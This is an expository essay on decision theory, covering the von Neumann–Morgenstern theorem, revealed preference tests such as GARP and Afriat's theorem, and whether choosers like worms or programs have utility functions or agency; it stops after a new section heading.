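# Choice, Utility Functions and Agency in Animals and Machines

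## What a utility function is and what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Decision theory is the study of how choices relate to what a chooser wants and believes. One of its basic tools is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, biologists to describe foraging animals, and computer scientists to describe artificial systems. Taking some things and leaving others, as a worm, a shopper and a computer program all do, is not enough to show that something has a utility function, still less that it is an agent.

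The word "agent" implies more than choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. Bradley's philosophical introduction, *Decision Theory* (2014), requires an agent to have the resources to represent, evaluate and change an environment coherently. Under either definition, something could choose without being an agent, so "chooser" is the safer word for anything that takes one option when it could have taken another. Three claims about a chooser need separate evidence: that a utility function describes its choices, that something inside it functions as a utility function, and that it is an agent.

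The best-known result linking preferences to utility appeared in 1944, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It gives conditions under which numbers can represent a chooser's preferences, including preferences about risk. The result is a representation theorem, a proof that a chooser whose preferences meet certain axioms acts as if maximizing some function. The first edition discussed the matter mainly in words, and von Neumann and Morgenstern added the full proof as an appendix to the second edition of 1947. The theorem bears directly on the claim about description, and most of the disagreement about the theorem concerns what else it implies.

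### Ranking outcomes

An outcome is what a choice brings about, under a stated description. An observer may describe "a banana" and "a banana when an apple was on offer" as one outcome or as two, and the same behaviour can look consistent under one description and inconsistent under the other.

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. A ≽ B means that A is at least as preferred as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the chooser strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither holds, the chooser does not rank the two options. A relation is complete if it ranks every pair, and transitive if A ≽ C holds whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C do.

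For a finite set of options, there is a utility function u, with u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B, if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. One such function sets u(A) to the number of options B for which A ≽ B. Any other numbers that rank the options the same way work equally well, so economists call this kind of utility ordinal.

Making choices does not guarantee the two properties. A chooser might reliably take A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function on {A, B, C} would then need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. So the chooser has no utility function on these options, even though it always makes the same choice from each pair. When all three options are available, it strictly prefers another option to whichever one it takes. Bradley states the general result, with a proof by the economist Amartya Sen: the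 rule "take an option to which nothing available is strictly preferred" always yields a choice if and only if the strict preferences contain no cycle.

Sensible comparisons can produce cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who compares cars by whatever feature is most salient in each pair: speed for A and B, safety for B and C, beauty for A and C. This person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome would reply that a fully specified car does not become more or less desirable depending on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, the description of the outcome should include that change. Treating "A when C is the alternative" as a separate outcome removes the cycle, but it also removes much of the content of the claim that the buyer is consistent, because no outcome now appears in more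 than one comparison.

Incomplete preferences also rule out a utility function, but Bradley describes how a set of functions can represent them if they are transitive. A ≽ B then holds when every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. If some functions give A the higher number and others give B the higher number, the chooser does not rank the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already remarked that dropping completeness would lead to a many-dimensional notion of utility, but they thought it more complicated and less satisfactory and did not pursue it.

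Even a complete and transitive ranking can lack a utility function if the set of options is infinite. Bradley's example is lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Someone with these preferences always chooses the option with more of one good, however small the difference, and considers a second good only to break ties. If both goods vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers to the options can reproduce the ranking.

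### From order to distance

Ordinal utility is of little help with risky options, because it ranks prizes without measuring how far apart they are in value. For example, one gamble might offer even chances of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another even chances of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average utility, 3 against 2.5. But if only the order of the numbers matters, the 5 could just as well be a 10. That change keeps the ranking of the prizes but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

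In 1944 most economists treated utility as only a ranking of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this premature. They compared it with the early study of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but couldn't say by how much until thermometry supplied a scale. To measure utility, they used lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability.

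Von Neumann and Morgenstern give the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The person must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that a 50–50 chance device will fill with tea or milk. Taking the coffee is evidence that the person's preference for coffee over milk is stronger than their preference for tea over coffee, and taking the gamble is evidence of the opposite. The comparison comes from one more choice between two options, so the person never has to report how strong a preference is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they had not assumed any ability to do so.

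The expression pX + (1−p)Y denotes the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. X and Y may themselves be lotteries, and the theory treats a lottery over lotteries as the same option as a single draw with the same final chances. For instance, an even chance between C and a further 50–50 draw of A or B counts as 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. The theory doesn't cover a chooser that cares about the number of draws, perhaps because it enjoys suspense, unless the description of the outcomes includes the suspense. The theory also takes the probabilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as long-run frequencies so that the measurement of utility would not depend on the chooser's own guesses about what is likely.

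### The four axioms

The theorem concerns a preference relation over all lotteries one can build from a finite set of outcomes. The wording of the axioms varies, and the version below follows EJT's essay *There are no coherence theorems*.

- Completeness: for all lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The chooser ranks every pair.
- Transitivity: for all lotteries X, Y and Z, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The rankings of pairs fit together into one order.
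- Independence: for all lotteries X, Y and Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z. Mixing the same third thing into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the chooser prefers.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A small enough chance of the worst option does not spoil the best, and a small enough chance of the best does not redeem the worst.

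Completeness and Transitivity are the conditions for ordinal utility, applied to lotteries. The other two axioms turn the order into a scale.

The case for Independence rests on a person receiving only one of a lottery's prizes, whereas butter can change the value of bread because people eat them together. Both mixtures give the same chance of Z, so it seems that only the difference between X and Y should matter. Many people nonetheless violate Independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

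Continuity rules out any outcome so good or so bad that no probability, however small, could offset it. If a person prefers ten dollars to nothing and nothing to death, the axiom implies that a gamble between ten dollars and death is better than getting nothing when the chance of death is small enough. This can look absurd, and many people say they would never accept such a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

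### The theorem and how the proof works

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

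A sketch of the proof also shows how to measure u. Completeness and Transitivity rank the outcomes from a best, b, to a worst, w. If the chooser is indifferent among all of them, u can be constant. Otherwise, let u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. The lotteries pb + (1−p)w, for each p between 0 and 1, form a scale between these two values, and Independence guarantees that a higher p always makes a better lottery.

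If an outcome x lies strictly between b and w, the chooser prefers the lottery to x when p is close to 1 and prefers x to the lottery when p is close to 0, so its preference switches at some point in between. At that point, the chooser can't strictly prefer either one. If it still strictly preferred the lottery, then by Continuity it would also prefer the lottery at a slightly lower p, and the switch would have to happen lower down. The same reasoning rules out a strict preference for x. By Completeness, the chooser can compare any two options, so it must be indifferent at the switching point, and u(x) is the value of p there.

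The utilities of the outcomes determine how the chooser ranks lotteries. If a lottery L gives each prize xᵢ with probability pᵢ, we can replace each xᵢ with the lottery between b and w that the chooser finds exactly as good, which gives b with probability u(xᵢ). Given the four axioms, the chooser is indifferent between L and the lottery that results. Its only final prizes are b and w, and the total chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the expected utility of L. Since the chooser prefers a higher chance of b, they prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

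The converse, that preferences described by expected utility satisfy the axioms, is easier to prove. Completeness and Transitivity hold because real numbers are ordered. Independence holds because mixing Z into both X and Y multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p without changing its sign. Continuity holds because expected utility changes continuously with the probabilities. A chooser that violates any axiom therefore has no expected-utility description over those lotteries.

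The same construction shows that u is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Suppose another function v also represents the preferences. The chooser is indifferent between x and the lottery that yields b with probability u(x) and w otherwise, so v must satisfy v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w). Rearranging gives v(x) = [v(b) − v(w)]u(x) + v(w), where v(b) − v(w) is positive because b is preferred to w. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way.

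### An example with fruit

A chooser likes apples best, bananas second and cherries least. An experimenter offers bananas against various gambles and finds that the chooser is indifferent between a banana and a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry. If we set u(apple) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0, then u(banana) = 0.7.

The theorem can then predict the choice between two new lotteries. One gives a banana with probability 60% and a cherry otherwise. The other gives an apple with probability 45% and a cherry otherwise. The theorem predicts that the chooser will take the apple lottery, even though the banana lottery is more likely to yield something better than a cherry. A banana is worth a 70% chance of an apple, so a 60% chance of a banana is worth a 42% chance of an apple (0.6 × 0.7), which is less than the 45% chance the apple lottery offers.

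Replacing u with 20u + 5 gives the apple a utility of 25, the banana 19 and the cherry 5, but it doesn't change any of the choices.

| Option | Expected value of u | Expected value of 20u + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Banana for certain | 0.70 | 19.0 |
| 70% apple, 30% cherry | 0.70 | 19.0 |
| 60% banana, 40% cherry | 0.42 | 13.4 |
| 45% apple, 55% cherry | 0.45 | 14.0 |

Other changes of scale can misrepresent the chooser's preferences. Squaring u keeps the fruits in order but lowers the banana to 0.49, while a 70% chance of an apple still has an expected utility of 0.70. The squared scale therefore ranks the gamble above the banana, although the chooser is indifferent between them. Every permissible change preserves the ratios of differences in utility. On both scales in the table, the step from cherry to banana is 7/3 times the step from banana to apple. But the banana's utility is 70% of the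 apple's on the first scale and 76% on the second, so it is meaningless to say that a banana is 70% as good as an apple.

The example also shows how the theorem could fail to describe a chooser. Under the axioms, the ranking of three fruits and one indifference determine the chooser's preferences over infinitely many lotteries. If the chooser takes the 60% chance of a banana, either it violates an axiom, its preferences changed between trials, or the experimenter mismeasured the indifference point.

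### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes nothing about how a chooser arrives at its choices. One chooser might multiply probabilities by stored values, another might follow habits that happen to satisfy the axioms, and a third might look up each answer in a table. If their preferences over lotteries agree, they have the same utility function in the theorem's sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wondered whether they had shown too much, and replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate." Bradley concludes that such a function only describes a chooser's preferences numerically, and that its mere existence neither explains nor justifies them. He thinks there are independent scientific grounds for treating beliefs and preferences as causes, but no such grounds for treating utilities as additional causes.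 The theorem gives no reason to revise that last claim, but examining a chooser's brain or program might. A signal there that tracked the value of options and drove the choice between them would be a reason to revise it for that chooser.

The theorem also does not measure strength of feeling. The banana may score 0.7 because the chooser likes bananas nearly as much as apples, or because it dislikes gambling and will give up a lot to avoid a draw. Similarly, a person who prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing can satisfy all four axioms. The utility of £50 is then more than halfway from the utility of nothing to that of £100, but we can't tell from this whether the second £50 would bring less pleasure than the first or whether the person is wary of risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered whether the act of taking a chance might itself bring pleasure or displeasure.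 They concluded that they could not formulate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at the level of their axioms.

The theorem also provides no way to compare utilities between people. Two people could have the same preferences among all lotteries over the three fruits, and so be described by the same function, even if one loves apples and hates cherries while the other can barely tell them apart. An observer may set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, but this is a convention, and it would be equally permissible to multiply one person's numbers by 20. Sums such as "total utility" therefore have no meaning without a further assumption that makes the units comparable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern twice reminded readers that they were considering one person at a time.

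The theorem is conditional, and it does not show that any real chooser meets its conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about Completeness in particular. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither pick a favourite from two alternatives nor call them equal, and they called the matter a question of fact. This doubt seems plausible in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Bradley adds that a person who expects decisive information soon would sometimes be wrong to form a preference before it arrives. EJT points out that forcing a choice does not remove the problem, because a chooser may still pick arbitrarily when it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option. EJT also notes that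 the theorem does not mention money pumps, which are series of individually acceptable trades that leave a chooser worse off by its own preferences. The theorem therefore leaves open whether violating the axioms harms the chooser.

A record of behaviour can show that a chooser violates the axioms, but it can't show that the chooser satisfies all of them, because any record is finite and the axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes. The preference relation also describes only one moment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the complications of time by placing all the events they considered at one standard moment, preferably in the near future. A chooser could therefore satisfy every axiom on both Monday and Tuesday with a different utility function each day.

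Later theorems relax parts of von Neumann and Morgenstern's setup. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a chooser's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences over acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world. Ethan Bolker proved a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which beliefs and desires are both about propositions. In this version, a chooser's preferences do not always determine a single set of probabilities.

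### Three readings of "has a utility function"

People can mean three different things when they say that a chooser has a utility function, and the theorem supports some of them more than others. Bradley draws a parallel distinction about the claim that choices are "based on" preferences, which can be read as describing the choices, explaining them, or justifying them.

In the modest sense, a chooser has a utility function if some utility function describes its choices. If the axioms hold, the theorem is enough to establish this. Bradley attributes the corresponding view of preferences to economists of the revealed preference school, who infer a chooser's preferences from what it takes when something else is available.

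A stronger reading is that a state or process inside the chooser plays the part of a utility function by registering how good the options are and so helping to produce the choice. The theorem does not establish this, because choices can fit a utility function with no such state behind them, as with the look-up table. A chooser might also contain a well-ordered scale of values and still choose in cycles, because the step that compares the values is noisy or faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices and is not identical with them. Extending this view from preferences to numerical utilities would take a further argument.

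On the remaining reading, which is normative, a chooser without a utility function would be irrational. The reference entry *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximize expected utility. Rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and any preferences that satisfy the axioms maximize the expectation of some function, so rational preferences do too. The theorem proves only the second claim. The normative part is the first premise, that rationality requires the axioms, and someone who finds Completeness or Independence optional can accept the mathematics and reject the conclusion. Even if the argument succeeds, it requires only that people's preferences agree with expected utilities, not that they calculate them. It is also unclear what it would mean to call a worm irrational.

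The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that no single interpretation of utility can serve all of decision theory's purposes. Buchak (2009) explains the argument in a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*. If utility only measures preference, and preference is whatever choice reveals, then a person's utilities cannot explain what caused the choice. If utility measures how good the outcomes really are, it gives a standard for criticizing choices, but it does not explain them, and people have no direct access to it when they deliberate. Buchak finds this largely convincing, but she doubts Bermúdez's further claim that decision theory can therefore serve none of these purposes, since different interpretations might serve different ones. Her position seems more reasonable, and it means that evidence for one reading of "has a utility function" does not automatically support the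 others.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires only a set of lotteries and a relation on that set with the right formal properties. Decision theorists usually start by assuming that the relation belongs to an agent, but the proof neither uses nor supports that assumption, however the theorem is interpreted.

Five views of what we can conclude from the theorem recur in the literature. On the behavioural interpretation, preferences and utilities only describe patterns of choice, so a chooser whose choices are consistent enough has a utility function and there is nothing more to discover. On the mentalist interpretation, preferences and utilities are real states of the chooser that help cause its choices. A more deflationary view is that any behaviour fits some utility function if the observer describes the outcomes finely enough. Defenders of coherence arguments hold that a sufficiently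 capable chooser will come to have a utility function, because any other pattern of preferences exposes it to avoidable losses. On the predictive view of agency, a thing is an agent if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires.

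## The view that preferences are patterns of choice

Economists have developed the behavioural interpretation as revealed preference theory. On this view, "the chooser prefers A to B" means only that it takes A, or would take A, when B is also available. The theory provides a way to check whether any utility function fits a finite record of choices.

### From the weak axiom to GARP

The programme began with a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Beck (2024) traces its history in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Economists of the time analysed demand in terms of each consumer's ranking of options, and many regarded utility as unmeasurable. Samuelson thought this left economics on weak empirical foundations. He wanted to derive the same predictions about demand from purchases alone, without mentioning utility.

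His condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, and p·x is the total cost of bundle x at prices p. Suppose a chooser spends its whole budget on x at prices p, and on another occasion spends its whole budget on a different bundle y at prices q. The weak axiom says:

if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·y < q·x

If the chooser buys x when it could have afforded y, it reveals a preference for x. If it later buys y, it must therefore be unable to afford x.

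For example, suppose there are two goods, and (4, 1) stands for four units of the first and one of the second. A chooser buys (4, 1) when the prices are (2, 1), and (1, 4) when the prices are (1, 2).

| Prices | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 9 |

Each purchase costs 9, and the other bundle would have cost 6 each time. The first purchase reveals a preference for (4, 1) over (1, 4) and the second reveals the opposite preference, so the two contradict each other. The chooser buys more of each good when its price is higher.

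If we swap the purchases, the contradiction disappears. The chooser now spends 6 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 9. It could not have afforded the other bundle either time, so neither purchase is evidence of how it ranks the two.

The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time, which is not enough when there are three or more goods. Suppose a chooser shops for fruit on three days and each day buys one of three pairs: an apple and a cherry, an apple and a banana, or a banana and a cherry.

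| Prices of apple, banana, cherry | Apple and cherry | Apple and banana | Banana and cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 (bought) | 3 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 4 (bought) | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 (bought) |

No two of these purchases contradict each other. When the chooser bought the apple and banana, for instance, the apple and cherry would have cost 5, more than it spent. But the chooser revealed a preference for apple and cherry over apple and banana on the first day, for apple and banana over banana and cherry on the second, and for banana and cherry over apple and cherry on the third. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

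Samuelson's axiom therefore implied less than ordinal utility theory, which he wanted to replace. According to Beck, it did not imply the theory's prediction that a rise in the price of tea changes the demand for coffee as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes the demand for tea, once we compensate the buyer for lost purchasing power. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he could not see why this was important. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger axiom, which rules out cycles of any length, does imply this prediction. Samuelson then said that he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of ordinal utility.

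Most researchers now test a version called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982. A bundle x is revealed preferred to a bundle y if the chooser bought x when y would have cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. Under GARP, if x is revealed preferred to y, the chooser never buys y when x would have cost less. Unlike Houthakker's axiom, GARP allows for ties, so a chooser that is indifferent between two bundles of equal cost can buy one today and the other tomorrow without violating it.

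### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 connects this kind of consistency to utility. Suppose an observer has a finite list of purchases, with bundle xₜ bought at prices pₜ, and all prices are positive. The theorem says that three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
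- There is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in every good, that gives each purchase at least as high a number as any other bundle the chooser could have afforded at the time.

Uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is roughly how much utility an extra unit of money would have brought then. The inequality limits how much better another bundle can be. If xₛ would have cost 3 more than the chooser spent on occasion t, its utility can exceed Uₜ by at most 3λₜ. If it would have cost 3 less, its utility must be at least 3λₜ below Uₜ, since otherwise the chooser could have done better by buying it and spending the remaining 3 on something else.

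Given numbers that satisfy the inequalities, we can write down a utility function. For any bundle x, let U(x) be the smallest of the values Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across all the purchases. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) = Uₜ. Any bundle that costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ has a utility of at most Uₜ, because the term in brackets is then zero or negative. So no affordable bundle has a higher utility than the one the chooser bought. The harder part of the proof shows that suitable numbers exist whenever the purchases satisfy GARP.

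In the first shopping example, with the purchases numbered 1 and 2, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no solution exists. After the swap, the inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ + 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 3λ₂, which hold if both utilities are 0 and both λs are 1. The resulting function assigns a bundle (a, b) a utility equal to the smaller of 2a + b − 6 and a + 2b − 6.

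Other solutions fit the same purchases. Setting U₂ to 3 gives the smaller of 2a + b − 6 and a + 2b − 3. This function ranks (4, 1) above (1, 4), while the previous one ranks them equally. A chooser that passes the test has at least one utility function that fits its record, but the record may not determine how it ranks even the bundles it bought. The utility numbers are also only ordinal. A chooser can pass GARP whether or not its preferences over lotteries satisfy Independence.

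The theorem needs some restriction on what counts as a utility function, since a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. It is enough to require that, for every bundle, there is a slightly different one the chooser would like better. If a function that meets this requirement fits a finite set of purchases, so does one that is also concave, meaning that further units of a good never add more utility than earlier ones.

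Economists use these tools to fit a utility function to observed choices and then predict choices in new situations. Beck notes the irony that a programme meant to remove utility from economics produced methods for constructing it.

### How badly a chooser fails, and how hard the test is

GARP is pass or fail, and one small slip in a long record is enough to fail. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index. Before comparing bundles, we multiply each budget by a number e between 0 and 1, so that a purchase only reveals a preference over bundles that were cheaper by some margin. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains. In the first shopping example this is 6/9, or about 0.67, which we can read as the chooser wasting up to a third of its money. If the rejected bundle had cost 8.9 each time, the index would be about 0.99, and we could reasonably blame the failure on carelessness.

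Other indices measure different aspects of the failure. One is the size of the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other, here one out of two. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed an index based on how much money a trader could extract from the chooser with a money pump. In this example, the trader could buy (1, 4) for 6 at the first prices and sell it to the chooser for 9 at the second, then buy (4, 1) for 6 at the second prices and sell it to the chooser for 9 at the first. The trader would make 6 from a chooser who spends 18, so the index is one third.

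A high score is only impressive if the test was hard to pass. In 1987, Stephen Bronars suggested checking this by simulating choosers that pick random points on each budget line and counting how many fail. With two goods, two occasions, a budget of 9 each time and the prices in the example, the lines cross at (3, 3). Choosers contradict themselves only if they pick from the third of each line that is inside the other budget. If every point on a line is equally likely, the chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so about 89% of random choosers pass.

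If the budget lines never cross, everyone passes the test. For example, if prices stay the same and the budget doubles, whatever the chooser buys with the larger budget was unaffordable with the smaller one, so the two choices cannot contradict each other. Household spending data can have this weakness, because incomes often grow more than relative prices change. An experimenter can avoid it by choosing budgets that cross often. Ten budgets that all cross one another give 45 pairs in which a random chooser could contradict itself, as well as many longer chains. The test is informative about a shopper, an animal or a program only if random choice would usually fail it.

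### Gul and Pesendorfer's "mindless" economics

A researcher could use all of these methods and still believe that preferences are states of mind. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer rejected that combination. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended economics against proposals to rebuild it on psychology and neuroscience. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the version published in 2008:

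- Evidence: economists should test their theories only against evidence about what people choose.
- Content: an economic theory says nothing beyond its implications for choice, so two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.
- Method: an economic theory should represent choice behaviour, ideally as the maximization of some function.

The reason for the first claim is partly practical. In a passage quoted by the blog Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economic data come in the form of choices. No medical examination can measure someone's aversion to risk, they say, so economists must infer it from the risks the person takes. They object to using brain scans or questionnaires to confirm or refute a model that is only about choices, though Noahpinion stresses that they have no objection to psychology as a source of ideas for economic models.

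That objection is strongest when the psychological finding and the economic prediction concern different subjects. If an economist predicts only that people will buy less petrol when the price rises, finding that they don't think about utility at the pump is no evidence against the prediction. A commentary on Econlib (2006) calls this part of the argument sensible, since a study of cats could never refute a theorem about prime numbers, but criticises Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to settling the matter by definition.

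The content claim is much stronger than the evidence claim, and it is the one that matters for whether a chooser has a utility function. Someone could accept that choices are the only evidence and still treat them as evidence of something else. *How mindless is standard economics really?* objects formally that standard economics has content that no general procedure for eliciting choices could reveal. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer's content claim is a proposal to cut back the economics they set out to defend, not a description of it.

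### Thoma's case for leaving out the mechanism

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural interpretation without claiming that minds are unscientific or unobservable. She argues that leaving the causes of choice out of the model is useful because they vary so much. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and psychologists broadly agree that people use different methods in different situations. A model that describes only the resulting choices can cover all these cases. Researchers have also applied such models successfully to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. The model requires only that the chooser respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its options.

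The reference to belief is a concession to a well-known objection to the behavioural view. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts the objection's starting point, that an observer has to describe the options in a way that respects the chooser's beliefs about them. But she argues that this only brings beliefs into the description of the options, and that preferences themselves can remain patterns of choice.

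Thoma's main argument concerns how detailed the objects of preference have to be. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each time. If the outcomes are simply "coffee" and "tea", Thoma's choices conflict. Indifference does not explain them, because each day she would have made the same choice even if that drink had been slightly harder to find. She prefers the taste of coffee, but chose tea on the second day because she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm.

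The flatmate can describe her choices as consistent only if he distinguishes coffee on a free day from coffee before a meeting. To predict her choices on other mornings, he would also need to include whether she is late, how good the coffee is, and whether the milk is running out. The preferences in his model are therefore between long, detailed descriptions. The desires that explain her behaviour in everyday terms are much simpler. She likes coffee, and she wants to be calm in meetings.

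This creates a problem for anyone who thinks the model's preferences are states of mind. They would have to say that Thoma has an attitude towards each detailed description, but she thinks people often have no such attitudes. On a free morning, still half asleep, she thinks of coffee and makes some. She doesn't think about having no meeting, even though a meeting would have changed her choice. She still chooses intentionally and for a reason, so her choice isn't a reflex.

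A mentalist could reply that some unconscious process must weigh the considerations and produce an overall preference. Thoma agrees that something like weighing may happen, but she sees no reason to think that it produces a preference which then produces the choice. The process might lead straight to the choice, and the simpler theory leaves out the extra step. She also thinks that the extra step would explain very little. If we ask a child why she swapped one trading card for another and she answers that she preferred it, we still don't know what she liked about the card. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) likewise argues that the best explanations usually cite attitudes to particular aspects of an option, which are only partial evaluations of it.

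A description of someone's choices can explain something even if it doesn't identify their causes. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) argues that revealed preferences explain by unification, that is, by showing that many separate choices belong to one pattern. The economist Ian Little suggested something similar in 1949 when he compared such a theory to a map of England, which makes sense of the terrain even though mapmakers construct it from the terrain alone.

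### Beck's answers

Beck replies that views other than the behavioural one can also leave out the mechanism. Functionalists about the mind define a mental state by its causal role (what causes it and what it does) rather than by what it is made of, so they can say that two choosers share a preference even if very different processes produce it. This keeps economics separate from neuroscience and independent of any particular psychological theory, and lets the same model cover many kinds of chooser.

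How far this answers Thoma depends on how strictly the functionalist defines the right causal role. If any process that produces consistent choices has that role, functionalism is as general as the behavioural view but adds little to the claim that the choices are consistent. If the role requires a distinct state that registers the value of the options, functionalism is more informative but covers fewer choosers. It might exclude, for example, a program that looks up its choices in a table.

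Beck responds to the coffee example by arguing that scientific theories can help define the causal role of a preference, so a functionalist need not look for something that resembles an everyday desire. Thoma's preference could then be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on free days and tea before meetings, even though she is unaware of parts of it and some parts stay inactive when she has no meeting. This seems to me the better of his two answers, because Beck can accept her account of the half-asleep morning and still identify something in her that counts as a preference.

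Beck also thinks that Thoma's argument from simplicity proves too much. Even when someone has deliberately formed an overall judgement in favour of coffee, "She chose coffee because she preferred it" is a thin explanation of a single choice. If that were a reason to discard preferences, it would count against every account of them.

Beck argues that preferences do better at explaining large sets of choices. Suppose an observer only sees Thoma on free days and gives her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function accurately summarises what she did, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, because it rules out her actual mechanism, which responds to meetings. Beck thinks that attributing a utility function narrows down the processes that could have caused the choices, and so gives causal information without specifying the details. The philosophers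 Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a program explanation. Beck says the behavioural view can't offer one because it makes no claim about what causes the choices.

The example is a strong objection to the view that preferences are the choices a chooser has actually made. It is a weaker objection to Thoma, whose definition includes the choices a chooser would make. She can also say that the observer's function is wrong, because it gives the wrong answer for days with meetings. But a claim about what someone would choose goes beyond the choices observed so far, and the natural reason to trust it is that some stable feature of the chooser will keep producing the same pattern. Defenders of the behavioural view don't have to describe that feature, but their predictions depend on there being one.

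### What passing the test implies about agency

If the behavioural interpretation is right, a worm, a firm or a program that passes a demanding test has preferences and a utility function in the only sense decision theory uses. Dietrich and List note that economists already apply their models to firms and animals, and biologists can run the same kind of test on worms by offering them food. For a worm that passed, there would be no further question within decision theory about whether it really prefers one food to another.

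None of this makes the worm an agent in the sense of something that can deliberate, or that represents and evaluates its environment. The generality that Thoma values also makes the test poor evidence of agency. If the model fits any consistent chooser, whatever its mechanism, a good fit can't show which mechanism produces the choices.

A program that chooses its purchases at random would pass the two-budget test above eight times out of nine. When it passed, the version of the view that counts only actual choices would imply that it has preferences between bundles, which is hard to accept. The version that includes hypothetical choices avoids this result, since the program would almost certainly make inconsistent choices over enough crossing budgets. But a program following a simple rule such as "spend half the budget on each good" would pass however many budgets the experimenter tried,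 because its choices would always maximize the product of the two quantities. A person who shops carelessly would still be an agent despite failing the test.

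## The view that preferences are states that cause choices

The mentalist interpretation takes preferences to be states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. According to Beck, most philosophers of economics hold some version of this view. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods chooses as if it maximized a utility function, but it need not contain anything that compares one bundle of goods with another. On the mentalist interpretation, its choices therefore don't show whether it has preferences.

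### What kind of state a preference is

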